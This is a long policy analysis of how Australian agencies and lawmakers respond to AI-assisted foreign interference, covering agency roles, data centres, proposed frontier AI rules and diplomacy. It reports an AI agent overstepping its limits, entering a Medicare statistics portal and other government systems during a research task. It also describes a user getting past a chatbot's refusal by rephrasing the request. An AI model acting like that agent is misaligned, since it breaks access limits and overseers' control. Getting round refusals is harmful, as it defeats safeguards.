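Several parts of the Australian government share responsibility for dealing with a suspected foreign operation. ASIO usually investigates, the Australian Federal Police (AFP) makes any arrests, and ministers decide whether to accuse a foreign government. The agencies have said a lot publicly about AI and hacking but little about AI and interference. As far as the public record shows, companies, journalists and researchers, rather than the agencies, uncovered the AI-assisted operations aimed at Australians.

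### How a case moves between agencies

Suppose a recording spreads on Facebook four weeks before a federal election. In it, a Melbourne candidate seems to promise a foreign diplomat that she will stop criticising his government. The recording is a deepfake, and 300 fake personas are sharing it. Lina, a community leader, says publicly that it is false. That night a stranger rings to tell her that police have visited her brother overseas.

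The candidate would probably notice first, because she knows she never said it. Meta might spot the accounts from their behaviour, and an AI company might spot the operators if they used its model. ASIO could already know if it has a source inside the foreign government. Investigators would be more interested in Lina's phone call than in the recording, because a business that makes deepfakes for advertising money has no reason to threaten someone's brother.

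| Body | What it could do about this case | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| ASIO | Find out who is behind the recording and the call, warn the candidate and Lina | Arrest or charge anyone |
| AFP | Gather evidence for a court, make arrests | Arrest someone overseas without another country's help |
| Counter Foreign Interference Taskforce, which brings ASIO and the AFP together | Choose between disrupting the operation and building a criminal case | Use secret intelligence in court without some risk to its sources |
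| Coordination centre in Home Affairs | Get departments working together, advise communities at risk | Run a criminal investigation |
| Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the signals intelligence and cyber security agency | Trace the operators' computers overseas | Spy on Australians without special permission |
| Electoral Integrity Assurance Taskforce | Help the AEC judge the threat to the election, pass the case to the right agency | Order Facebook to remove the recording |
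| Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade | Protest to the ambassador, advise on sanctions | Investigate people in Australia |

The hardest handover is from ASIO to the police, because ASIO may act on an informant's word or an intercepted call, while the AFP needs evidence that can survive a challenge in court. In the joint taskforce, officers from both agencies can work out early whether a trial is realistic. One of its cases is that of the man whom a foreign regime has pursued for ten years. According to the June 2026 speech that Gunaratna reprinted, ASIO supported him, raised his case with the regime's officials and referred it to the taskforce, which had recently started operating against the perpetrators.

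ASIO can also stop an operation without a trial. After an Australian official reported the fake consultant who wanted information about AUKUS, ASIO officers used the official's phone to call the spy in her own country. They showed her that they knew who she was and briefly explained Australia's espionage laws, and she hung up. RNZ (2025) reports that ASIO disrupted 24 major espionage and foreign interference operations in three years, while courts have convicted only two people under the 2018 interference laws.

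AI could make this kind of disruption less effective. A foreign service loses months of work when a trained officer's cover is exposed, but an operator who loses a fake persona can use AI to generate another the same afternoon.

Police depend on people like Lina to come forward, but many don't because they fear for their relatives or have learned to distrust any police force. The AFP sends liaison officers to meet migrant communities and publishes advice on foreign interference in several languages. This outreach becomes more valuable as AI improves, because software can flag a suspicious account but only Lina can tell police about the call. People in her community are also the most likely to notice when an account posing as a neighbour sounds like a foreign government.

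### What ASIO and the police have said about AI

Burgess's latest annual threat assessment speech, on 24 June 2026, offers almost no support for Wong's claim. He mentioned AI only when he said ASIO is "aggressively adopting new tools and techniques", including AI. The official summary, *Director-General of Security Annual Threat Assessment 2026* (National Intelligence Community, 2026), lists terrorism, sabotage, espionage and foreign interference but doesn't mention AI. The Reuters report *Australia's security environment degrading, spy chief warns* (Jose, 2026) opened with autocratic regimes, hackers and antisemitic extremists.

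ASIO may still consider AI important. Burgess predicted in February 2025 that AI would help foreign services, and in the 2026 speech he said there were many operations he couldn't talk about, including "attempts to manipulate our democracy". Some of those may have involved AI, but he gave the public no case that would confirm it.

One of Burgess's remarks bears on Wong's claim that AI makes interference cheaper. He called professional networking sites a low-cost, low-risk way for foreign services to recruit Australians, though he didn't attribute this to AI. LinkedIn had already cut the cost of making a first approach, but AI could also cut the cost of choosing whom to approach. In 2024, according to International Intrigue's *Australia’s spooks just dropped an explosive annual ‘Threat Assessment’*, Burgess complained that 14,000 Australians were advertising on LinkedIn that they had a security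 clearance or worked in intelligence. An officer who spent ten minutes on each profile would need more than 2,300 hours, well over a year of full-time work, while software could rank all 14,000 in an afternoon.

The AFP has been more specific. In his October submission to parliament, deputy commissioner McCartney predicted that the lines between state activity, crime and influence would blur. That would be a practical problem in the Melbourne case, because police can't tell which offence to investigate, or how urgent it is, until they know whether the recording came from a foreign government, a blackmailer or a page owner who wants clicks. They would have to do much of the work of tracing the source before they could decide whether the case was worth that effort.

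McCartney also expected police use of AI to raise problems of "evidentiary reliability, attribution, privacy, resourcing and prioritisation", Information Age reports. Reliability could be a problem if, for example, detectives use a model to summarise 10,000 chat messages and the summary names the wrong person as the sender of a threat. The defence could then use the mistake to attack the rest of the case. A defendant could also claim that a genuine recording is a deepfake, and prosecutors would have to spend time proving that it isn't.

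The AFP is adopting AI itself. Its commissioner, Krissy Barrett, said in October 2025 that it was developing new tools with universities and industry, according to Rintoul in *Australia Federal Police commissioner Krissy Barrett reveals how agency is using AI*. McCartney argues in his submission that governments and agencies will need stronger capabilities to identify and attribute malicious activity. Police have an obvious interest in saying so, but McCartney was also frank about the difficulties police face, which makes his submission more believable than a plain request for money.

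### What ASD's 4,400 warnings measure

ASD has made the strongest official statement about AI. Its annual cyber threat report, released on 27 October, calls AI the "defining force" in cyber threats over the past year, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026). ASD found that AI lets attackers discover software weaknesses faster and exploit them on a larger scale. It issued more than 4,400 warnings about potentially malicious activity during the year, 80 per cent more than in the previous 12 months.

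These figures measure hacking, not influence. ASD would have no reason to count the Melbourne deepfake unless the operators had also hacked a computer. The total also depends partly on how well ASD detects intrusions, so better detection will lead to more warnings even if the number of attacks stays the same. A rise in warnings also can't show how much of the increase AI caused.

Hacking can make later interference easier. According to ASD, state-sponsored hackers mostly wanted sensitive information. A foreign power could steal a dissident group's membership list, perhaps more quickly with AI, and then use it to ring members' parents.

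ASD said hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea had targeted Australia or its allies. It also described new threats from the unintended actions of AI agents, which don't involve a foreign power. A headline about an unprecedented AI threat covers several dangers, most of them different from the interference Wong described.

In August 2026, ASD also published guidance on the companies that sell AI. iTnews' *Foreign control of AI vendors a board-level risk, ASD says* reports that the guidance raises the issue of AI sovereignty, a country's control over the AI it depends on. A foreign government that controlled a chatbot company could, for instance, read what an Australian minister's staff typed into the chatbot.

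### Why a foreign power might want a data centre

On 22 November, two days before Wong's speech, The Age published an interview in which Burgess said that data centres and AI could expose Australia to foreign interference, according to The Star's *Australia spy chief warns of data centre, AI risks* (2026). Information Age's *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat* (2026) reports that he called data centres "equal hype, opportunity, and threat".

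Astro Awani's *Ketua perisik Australia beri amaran pusat data berisiko dedah maklumat sensitif*, a Malay-language report that relays an account from Russia's state news agency, describes Burgess's concern about projects whose true owner or source of money is unclear. In his hypothetical example, a foreign country secretly invests in a data centre to gain control of it, which gives it physical or remote access to the technology and information inside.

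Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, made a similar point. According to 葉, Burke said people who want to interfere will target this kind of capability once Australia has it on its own soil. Richard Marles, the defence minister, called data centres "a new vector", but added that the problem was in a sense not new.

Burgess and Burke warned that AI infrastructure could be a target, while Wong warned that AI could be used to interfere. An operator in Tehran can use AI to write fake articles without going near a data centre in Sydney, and a spy might copy files from that data centre without using AI. Burgess and Burke could both be right even if AI didn't make interference faster or cheaper.

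The owner of a data centre usually can't read everything in it, because customers control their own servers and encrypt what they store. But the owner hires the guards and technicians, decides who gets in, and controls the power and cables. A technician secretly working for a foreign service could attach a device to a server or steal a disk. The owner could also commit sabotage by cutting the power during a crisis.

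As with hacking, a foreign power would probably use this access for espionage first. A phone company's records could reveal a dissident's new address, and a bank's could show which officials are in debt. If the building housed a chatbot's servers, spies might learn what activists had asked it. They might also copy the files of a frontier model and run it in their own country, where the company couldn't monitor its use. Changing the answers a popular chatbot gives Australians would be harder, because it requires control of the company's software and not just its building.

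In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, lamplighter (2026) shared a Lawfare article warning that Chinese and American companies are leasing space in the same data centres, so a spy could get close to a target by renting space beside it. According to the article, American officials shut down a Chinese-owned data facility near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming in 2024 because they feared surveillance.

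Under Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, data centres that hold important data for governments or essential services must tell Home Affairs who owns and controls them. The law firm Allens explains in *Navigating the six key issues affecting data centre investment and operation* that the Act also requires operators of certain critical assets to maintain a risk management program. These operators must follow a prescribed cyber security framework and minimise the risk that sensitive operational information ends up outside Australia. Separately, under foreign investment law, a foreign buyer generally needs the Treasurer's approval before taking a substantial stake in such a business, whatever the price. The Treasurer can refuse or attach conditions.

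Neither set of rules would do much to stop the investor Burgess described, because that investor lies about who they are. An Australian front man spending a foreign government's money wouldn't apply for approval. The government could act under the rules once it discovered the deception, but somebody would first have to trace the money, just as they would to find the client behind a network of fake personas.

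Ministers have mostly talked about other conditions for data centres. In August, Grattan (2026) reported in *Albanese to seek state cooperation on data centres* that the prime minister wanted national data centre legislation and faced a fight with Queensland. In an interview, the industry minister, Ayres, discussed the government's expectations that developers supply their own power, pay for their grid connections, protect water supplies and benefit local research. The joint committee on AI recommended reserving computing capacity for domestic use and setting conditions for companies that train advanced models in Australia, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. These conditions are sensible, but a hidden foreign investor could meet all of them.

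The industry's lobbying also gives a hidden investor a way to get close to government. Astro Awani reports that Transparency International Australia found executives from ten leading data centre companies met officials 119 times in three years. The companies also used at least 64 lobbyists, including 29 former ministers. This lobbying is legal and isn't interference, but a lobbyist could unknowingly help a foreign government gain access to officials if nobody checks who is paying for the project.

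### How long it takes to name a culprit

Albanese publicly blamed Iran for the Melbourne synagogue attack nearly nine months after it happened. Burgess described the investigation of the two arson attacks as one of the most difficult and detailed in ASIO's recent history. A federal election campaign usually lasts five or six weeks, so at that pace the Melbourne candidate would learn who had faked her voice long after the election.

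Tracing an online operation could take more or less time than tracing an arson attack. Fake personas don't leave fingerprints or get caught on a petrol station's camera, but whoever has the right to see their account records, usually a foreign company, can do so at once. Since January 2024, an agreement with the United States has let Australian agencies send certain orders for data directly to American companies, so the AFP could ask Meta about the 300 accounts. But the AFP would need to know which accounts to ask about, and only Meta can search all its users for others that behave the same way. If the operators ran an open-weight model on their own machines, the AFP would have no AI company to ask for records.

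Australian agencies can get some help from foreign partners. iTnews' *ASIO boss warns Australian critical infrastructure systems "routinely" mapped* describes how ASIO and its American counterpart evicted one group of hackers and shut down their access around the world, including through computers in Australia.

Even when ASIO is confident, it may not be able to show why. Suppose an official in a foreign ministry secretly gives ASIO a photograph of an invoice, which shows that the ministry paid for the Melbourne deepfake. If only four people saw that invoice, publishing it could get the official killed. The government might still expel a diplomat based on the photograph, but prosecutors would need other evidence, and the public would have to take ASIO's word.

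McKay reported in *Australia's top spy calls out China for sabotage threat* that in November 2025 Burgess named China as a chief concern over attempts to hack telecommunications and infrastructure. China's foreign ministry accused him of spreading false narratives, according to Radio Exe. Australians without access to the intelligence can only decide which of them to trust. Burgess has the better record of openness, though this is a judgement about the institutions rather than the evidence.

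### When to tell the public

ASIO's directors-general rarely spoke outside closed briefings before Burgess gave his first public assessment in 2020, according to The Strategist's *Many, varied audiences for ASIO’s Annual Threat Assessment* (2026). He now uses publicity against ASIO's targets, sometimes without naming them. The New Daily (2025) reports that in November 2025, after warning that at least three countries were willing and able to kill people in Australia, he said those countries knew who they were and that he was "putting them on notice".

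The arson cases are the best evidence that exposing foreign interference works. Burgess said that Iran had protected the man who directed the synagogue attack and supported his illegal businesses, but that his backers became less enthusiastic once ASIO named Iran. After further pressure from police in Australia and overseas, the man went to prison. This is ASIO's own account of its success, but his imprisonment is a concrete result.

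Publicly exposing a small operation can backfire. A minister might denounce the Melbourne recording on national television, in front of two million viewers, when only 3,000 people have heard it. If 1 per cent of those viewers later remember the recording's accusation but forget that it was false, the minister has misled 20,000 people. It would be better to warn the candidate privately and ask Meta to remove the accounts. If half the electorate had already heard the recording, staying quiet would only hurt the candidate.

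Who makes the announcement also matters during an election, because ministers are candidates too. Voters might reasonably distrust a minister who declares that a foreign power is helping the opposition. The AEC is more neutral and can correct false claims about how to vote, but it can't know what a candidate said in private to a diplomat. Canada has dealt with this problem since 2019 by having a panel of senior public servants decide whether to tell the public.

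Publicizing an influence operation can also hurt people who had no part in it. In the Chinese campaign against data centres that OpenAI exposed in June, the operators posed as Americans and blamed the centres for higher power bills. Williamson argues that the lack of media attention suited the people behind the campaign. But many Americans object to data centres for their own reasons. *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) describes how the investor Kevin O'Leary said he had "irrefutable" evidence that people protesting against his project in Utah were proxies for the Chinese government. He later said he had no evidence, and he now faces a defamation suit.

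The same thing could easily happen in Australia. Information Age reports that a proposed data centre in regional Queensland, with Anthropic as its main tenant, drew almost 600 public submissions, and only two supported it outright. Some opponents were worried about the environment, and there is no sign that a foreign government organised them. If ASIO or an AI company finds fake accounts in that debate, it should publish the account names and estimate how many people saw their posts, so that nobody can use the discovery against the residents.

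## What responses did Wong signal, and would they reduce interference?

Wong promised stronger cyber defences, binding rules for frontier AI companies and more diplomacy on AI. These measures would do more to counter hacking and AI accidents than to counter the fake personas and invented journalists that foreign operators have used to target Australians. Compulsory incident reporting could do the most to reduce interference, but officials drafted that proposal to address models that behave in unintended ways, and foreign operators mostly use models that follow their instructions.

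### From no AI Act to a regulator

In the excerpts that Reuters published, Wong said the government was strengthening its "critical technology, infrastructure and cyber resilience" and legislating safety and security protections that would bind every frontier AI company operating in Australia. She also wanted to work with partners abroad so that the race to build advanced models "does not reward speed over prudence". She presented these measures as a response to AI in general. In the excerpts, she didn't promise a new disinformation bill, more money for ASIO or a quicker way to warn candidates about deepfakes.

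The promise of legislation is the most concrete response, and it reverses the government's earlier position. In *Ministerial Address to the Lowy Institute*, Ayres launched the National AI Plan in late 2025 and defended the decision not to build it around a single AI Act. He argued that privacy, consumer and workplace safety laws already applied to AI and that a catch-all law might only duplicate them. The plan instead gave $29.9 million to a new AI Safety Institute, which would advise regulators.

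By July 2026 the government wanted a law on AI. In *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney, Albanese promised mandatory national standards and a bill early in 2027. Most of the detail was about data centres and artists' copyright. SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan* (2026) summarised the framework as dealing with copyright, education, the workforce and energy. Four months before Wong's warning, Albanese also said that foreign states were already using AI to spread disinformation against democracies. But he left the response to the defence and home affairs ministers, who were working with their agencies and with the Five Eyes, Australia's intelligence partnership with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

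### The Medicare breach

The safety regulator came later, after an accident. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and into three other government systems. OpenAI found out in August but didn't tell the Australian government until mid-September, when it sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. OpenAI had used AI to help write the email, according to *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a report from Bot Mutiny, a website that tracks AI incidents. The company apologised on 29 September and again before the parliamentary inquiry into AI.

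The breach was not foreign interference. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* for its review describes a non-public OpenAI model that carried out "mis-aligned activity" during an internet research task, meaning it did something its developer had not intended. OpenAI is an American company, but nobody has suggested that the American government or any other foreign power directed the model, or that anyone used it to influence or threaten Australians. Albanese said the model didn't obtain any personal details.

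A foreign intelligence service could deliberately send an agent into the same portal, of course, and it wouldn't send an email afterwards.

The delay in disclosing the breach is more relevant to interference than the breach itself. Australia learned about the breach nearly three months later, and only because the company chose to disclose it. If a company took that long to report a foreign operation aimed at a federal election, the new government could be in office for weeks before ASIO found out.

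### What the government has decided, and what it is only considering

The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November, and Albanese announced a new regulator the same day. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), frontier companies will have to let independent evaluators test their models, keep their systems secure throughout development and use, and rapidly notify the government of incidents. The regulator will be able to impose significant penalties. According to Bot Mutiny, the government was also considering requiring companies to manage serious risks from their models, publish their safety frameworks and respond to updated standards.

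The recommendations are more tentative than the announcement. Under the one on reporting, the government would only "consider" making it mandatory, although Albanese has since committed to that. Under the one on criminal law, departments would explore two options, which they could combine. Parliament could create criminal penalties for companies that flagrantly ignore the regulator, or a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that did not take reasonable steps to prevent harm their models caused.

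Australia already has a similarly structured offence. Since 2024, a company has been liable if someone acting for it bribes a foreign official, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Prosecutors don't have to show that the directors knew about the bribe, which makes the approach attractive for AI. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Whoever drafts the AI offence would have to decide how "reasonable steps" applies to a model that behaves in ways its developers can't fully predict.

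The government has kept the review's findings secret. Albanese suggested that this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Outsiders can therefore read the 18 remedies but can't check whether they address the problems the review found. There is also no bill to read. New South Wales votes in March 2027, almost certainly before any of these duties take effect.

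### How the measures compare with the warning

The table sets the announced and proposed measures, along with the labelling guidance the government already had, against the three parts of Wong's claim.

| Measure | Faster | Cheaper | Harder to recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber resilience | Slows the theft of emails and membership lists | Makes hacking more expensive | Little effect |
| Risk duties on frontier companies | Brief delays when a model refuses | Adds no more than the cost of switching to an open-weight model | Companies may catch more accounts |
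| Independent testing | Little effect | Little effect | May show which models help with deception |
| Incident reporting | Earlier warning, if it covers misuse by customers | Little effect | Could help attribution a good deal |
| "Failure to prevent" offence | Little effect | Little effect | Gives developers a reason to keep better records |
| Labelling guidance | No effect | No effect | Exposes careless operators |
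| Agreements with other countries | Depends on what they share | Depends on who joins | Helps trace operators who work in several countries |

### Open-weight models and services abroad

Wong referred to "every frontier AI company that operates in Australia". A law with that scope could help counter fake personas run from any country, because it would apply to the company whose AI is used. OpenAI sells to Australians, so an Australian law could require it to look for foreign influence operations among its customers in Tehran as well. OpenAI and Anthropic already do this voluntarily, so a legal duty would matter most if one of them stopped or if a competitor had never started.

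The duty could also drive operators away from the companies that monitor them. For example, suppose ten operations target Australia, six using monitored services and four running open-weight models on their own machines. If the companies catch half of the six, they expose three operations. A strict new law might push them to catch five. But if three of the six operators switched to open-weight models in response, the companies would expose no more than before, even if they caught all three that remained.

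Not all operators would switch to open-weight models. The Iranians behind "Alice Johnson" kept using ChatGPT, although open-weight models were available and OpenAI was known to ban people like them. Commercial services are easier to use and often better. A law that hinders lazy operators has some value, since many are lazy, but a competent intelligence service can avoid it most easily.

Refusals don't delay an operator much either. ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, but the user soon came back and asked it to polish a report on a similar one. An evaluator could test for this weakness by asking a model to plan a smear campaign and then to tidy up notes from one. If the model refuses the first request but accepts the second, the regulator could ask the company to fix the weakness.

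For open-weight models, testing has to come before release, because a company can't recall a file that people have already downloaded. Australia could fine an American developer with a Sydney office for publishing a model without a proper evaluation, but a Chinese developer with no staff or assets in Australia would have little reason to respond to the regulator. Models that are already public are good enough to write Facebook comments, and they would remain available whatever Parliament does.

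The AI Safety Institute, which sits inside the industry department, would carry out the evaluations. Prins Ralston of the Australian Computer Society asked where the plan provided for the people to do this work, according to Information Age. The question is fair, because testing whether AI will help with deception takes people who know how real operators work, and probably some who read Persian, Russian or Chinese. The institute's $29.9 million in funding was announced in 2025, before anyone had proposed giving it these compulsory assessments.

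### What companies would have to report

Recommendation 3 covers AI safety reporting, "including but not limited to misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". Unlike the Medicare breach, which was both, an influence operation is usually neither, because a model that writes 50 posts in the voices of 50 Australians for a propagandist is doing what its user asked. The words "not limited to" allow Parliament to add this kind of misuse, which would be the most useful change it could make to the plan in response to Wong's warning.

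Suppose a company finds 40 accounts writing posts about AUKUS under invented Australian names. It can see how the accounts were paid for, when their owners log in and what language they use for their instructions. Sometimes it can also read their reports to a superior. ASIO could compare those details with what it knows from other sources, long before a public report appears. This would help with attribution, which most of the other measures do little about. But it would not identify a contractor's client if the contractor never typed the client's name, which is why Anthropic could not identify the French agency's client.

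The reporting deadline also matters. OpenAI exposed the operation behind "Alice Johnson" more than six months after her first article about Australia. A reporting law wouldn't necessarily have shortened that delay, because the deadline can run only from when the company notices something. But it would stop a company from withholding the information until its next threat report was ready.

A reporting rule would need to define carefully what companies must report. Political parties, unions and advertising agencies also produce large numbers of posts with AI, and a company afraid of penalties might report all of them. ASIO would then receive details of lawful Australian campaigning that it has no good reason to collect. A narrower trigger, such as invented identities together with signs of a foreign sponsor, would exclude most of these groups but would miss some operations whose sponsors hide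 well.

Recommendation 4 suggests protections to make companies less afraid of reporting. These would resemble the existing "limited use" rules, which restrict how cyber agencies can use what a company voluntarily tells them about an incident. The rules are meant to keep that information from leading to a regulator's fine. Such protections are in tension with Recommendation 8, because a company that reports early may be handing over the best evidence that it failed to take reasonable steps. Drafters could resolve this by protecting the report itself while leaving investigators free to find the same facts elsewhere, but a cautious company lawyer would still want to read the report several times before sending it, adding days to a process meant to be fast.

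### Would labels help?

Ayres said in 2025 that the National AI Centre had published guidance for businesses on when to label or watermark AI-generated material. The guidance is not binding, and Bot Mutiny does not list labelling among the new law's duties.

A watermark can show that a picture came from a particular company's software, as Google's did with the invented row between Peta Credlin and Murray Watt. That helps a fact-checker recognise the fake, but it doesn't identify who ordered it, since Google's tools have customers nearly everywhere. A company could also hide an account number in every image so that investigators could trace it to a user. But a government could use the same number to trace a cartoon of its president to the dissident who made it, so Australia would be building a tool for the regimes it accuses of hunting people abroad.

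### Cyber resilience and data centres

Cyber resilience is Wong's most practical promise against interference that starts with data theft. The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy Advisory*, official advice for federal government bodies, warns that frontier AI makes old systems and known flaws more dangerous, and calls the result a "vulnerability storm". In October 2026 the government took several of its websites down to patch them, after researchers overseas used AI to find flaws in a widely used programming language. If officials fix such flaws before a foreign service finds them, that service will have fewer stolen emails to leak during an election.

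The advice is for government bodies, though, and a dissident group's membership list is more likely to be on a volunteer's laptop. A foreign power looking for those members' parents would target the laptop rather than the department, so the government would have to pay for help well outside its own networks to protect the people ASIO worries about most.

The duty to keep models secure throughout development would help with one of the risks Mike Burgess associates with data centres. It could require a frontier company to encrypt its model files and control which technicians can get near the servers, so that a spy in the building would have trouble copying anything useful. It would not expose an investor who hides their identity.

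Albanese argued that Australia can set the terms because AI needs land and energy. This gives the government some leverage over companies that want to build in Australia, such as Anthropic, which plans to be the main tenant of a data centre in Queensland. It doesn't give the government leverage over troll farms, because they don't need to build anything in Australia.

### Non-proliferation and online safety

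Wong's case for diplomacy rests on two precedents, nuclear non-proliferation and online safety. She said Australia had helped shape the international order in both and intended to do so again with AI. She was comparing diplomatic roles, so she need not think AI resembles nuclear weapons. But those roles depended on features of the technologies, so the ways AI differs from the earlier technologies still matter.

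Australia joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty reluctantly. In *Tom Hughes Oration 2026*, Hastie (2026), the opposition's industry spokesman, recounts that Prime Minister John Gorton hesitated over the treaty in 1968 because he doubted that the United States would risk one of its own cities to defend an Australian one. Australia's atomic energy commission had told him in a secret paper that the country could build a nuclear weapon, but would need at least seven years if it already had a civil nuclear industry. Gorton signed the treaty in 1970, and his successor cancelled the reactor that would have preserved the option of building a weapon.

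Australia became much more active afterwards. In 1996, when India blocked a nuclear test ban treaty at the negotiating conference in Geneva, Australia took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. Australia also owns more than a quarter of the world's known uranium and sells it only to countries that accept safeguards. It therefore had both a diplomatic reputation and uranium that other countries wanted to buy.

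An international agreement on frontier AI training could slow the most dangerous AI without reducing the supply of fake Australian personas. Countries can check a promise not to build or test nuclear weapons because uranium is heavy, expensive to enrich and fairly easy for inspectors to count, and seismographs on other continents detect nuclear tests. They might also be able to monitor frontier training, which takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity in one place. But an influence operation needs only one computer and a model that anyone can download, so it has no comparable physical signs to monitor.

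Online safety is the better precedent for interference. Australia created a commissioner for children's online safety in 2015, a role that later became the eSafety Commissioner, and since December 2025 it has made social media platforms keep under-16s from holding accounts. Albanese recalled that other governments sought Australia out about the ban at the United Nations in September 2025. By July 2026, he said, more than 20 countries had similar restrictions or were introducing them. Other countries copied Australia's law without anyone negotiating a treaty.

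Platforms obey Australian rules because they want Australian users, who are also the people a foreign operation has to reach. Rules for platforms therefore fit the problem better than rules for model developers, but their reach is limited. In 2024 the eSafety Commissioner tried to make X remove a video of a stabbing in a Sydney church for users worldwide. X was willing to block it only in Australia. The Federal Court declined to extend a temporary order against the company, and the commissioner dropped the case. For most foreign interference, a block in Australia would be enough, since Australians are the audience. But migrants who read news from home through a VPN, which makes them appear to be in another country, would still see the material.

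A good precedent can also take years to set. In online safety, ten years passed between the first commissioner and the age limit. Other countries copied the age limit because it is simple to explain and parents in most countries wanted one. It would be harder to persuade voters to support a rule on reporting foreign misuse of AI, and some of the governments Australia would ask to copy it run interference operations themselves.

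### Partners, and China

In *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security*, Ayres and Charlton announced a memorandum under which Australia's AI Safety Institute will work more closely with its British counterpart. Neither institute would then have to test every new model alone. The terms of reference for the Medicare review also mention Australia's work towards common international standards for reporting AI incidents. If those standards covered misuse, a company could send one report to several governments. That would help against operations like the Sri Lankan anti-immigration pages, whose counterparts in Britain use the same methods. However, those pages appear to be commercial, so a reporting law aimed at foreign powers might not cover them.

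China is the difficult case for Wong's call for trust between countries, which Xinhua reported. The call fits the AI talks that Australia and China have agreed to hold, but Australian officials also accuse China of interference and hacking, and Beijing rejects the accusations.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a helpful precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of it together in the 1960s, while each had thousands of spies working against the other. They could agree because both feared more countries getting nuclear weapons. Australia and China might similarly agree on what to do when an AI agent escapes its instructions, because a Chinese hospital's database is as exposed as Australia's Medicare portal. Chinese companies also publish some of the open-weight models that operators use, so a deal without China would leave a large gap.

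Interference is different because one side is accusing the other of doing it on purpose. China could sign a promise not to interfere without admitting that it ever had. Australia would have no way to check, because interference is secret by definition and easy to deny when contractors carry it out. Sharing evidence would also be risky, because if Australian officials explained how they had linked 300 fake accounts to one office, its staff would know what to change.

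Talks can also make a government reluctant to complain, because a minister who has spent a year arranging a dialogue has a reason to delay naming the other side in public. That drawback would be easier to accept if the government discussed accidents with Beijing and left accusations to ASIO and the police.

### The opposition's case for speed

The Coalition thinks the greater danger is moving too slowly on AI. *AI rollout is a national security 'imperative'* (Brown, 2026) reported in July that James Paterson, the Coalition's defence spokesman, had called winning the AI race "a national security imperative". Paterson argued that countries with their own AI would gain a military edge, so authoritarian states could be expected to "throw sand in the gears" of their rivals. In this account, the main target of interference is AI itself, and a community that rejects a data centre may be serving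 a foreign power's interests.

The example given is the Chinese campaign against American data centres that OpenAI exposed. It shows that somebody in China thought the idea worth trying, but not that foreign posts have delayed any Australian project. Brown also quotes Jarryd Williamson of the Menzies Research Centre, a think tank linked to the Liberal Party. Williamson wants intelligence and electoral agencies to watch for state-linked campaigns around big infrastructure decisions and announce what they find. His proposal addresses interference more directly than most of the government's plan, provided the agencies also announce when they find nothing.

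Andrew Hastie draws the opposite lesson from Wong's own precedent. He thinks Australia made a mistake when it gave up the option of nuclear weapons, because it has depended on American protection ever since, and he warns against repeating that mistake through "AI non-proliferation". His best evidence is that on 13 June 2026, two days before he spoke, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its newest models, and Hastie found that he had lost access.

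If the AFP had built its tools for tracing fake accounts on one of those models, an order from Washington could have switched them off in the middle of an election. Dependence on American models is therefore a weakness in any plan to use AI against interference, and Hastie's remedy doesn't obviously fix it. He accepts that Australia is too far behind to build frontier models for now, and proposes attracting companies like Anthropic to build data centres here. But Anthropic would still have to obey an American order even if its servers were in Queensland. The quickest safeguard would be to run a good open-weight model on the government's own machines. It would be weaker than the best American models, but nobody else could turn it off, which makes such models attractive to Australia's intelligence services as well as foreign ones.

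Paterson and Hastie are also talking about several kinds of speed at once. Police and analysts who adopt AI slowly will probably fall behind the people they investigate. A delay in approving a data centre, or a few weeks of testing before a company releases a model, has much less effect on whether they keep up. The Coalition does support some scrutiny. Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026), in *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, claimed the parliamentary inquiry as the opposition's initiative, and Hastie wants an ambassador to the AI companies in Silicon Valley. News of the Medicare breach might have arrived sooner through an ambassador with contacts at those companies than it did through a public inbox.

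### The case for stricter rules

Others think the government has been too lenient. AI researcher Toby Walsh told the Guardian that the people who run AI companies should face criminal liability, because the companies are so rich that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough", Bot Mutiny reports. Several Australian experts had wanted OpenAI prosecuted over the Medicare breach, but it won't be. When reporters asked Albanese whether the breach would have broken the proposed laws, he did not answer directly.

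Hunter Jay, who directs the Sydney AI Safety Space, criticised the government's April 2026 reply to a Senate report that was by then 17 months old. In *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*, he said ministers were ignoring physical dangers from advanced AI and moving far too slowly to keep up with it. The November announcement answers part of this complaint, but the bill is still to come, and an operator can change models in an afternoon.

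Personal liability would get executives' attention, but it could also lead platforms to close legitimate accounts. Executives facing prison if their platform missed a foreign operation would want staff to close any account that looked suspicious. Someone in Sydney who writes in Persian about Iranian politics, uses a VPN and posts under a false name looks a lot like an Iranian operator, but may be hiding from one. A stricter law would therefore need a quick way to appeal, or it could silence some of the people that Australia's foreign interference policy is meant to protect.
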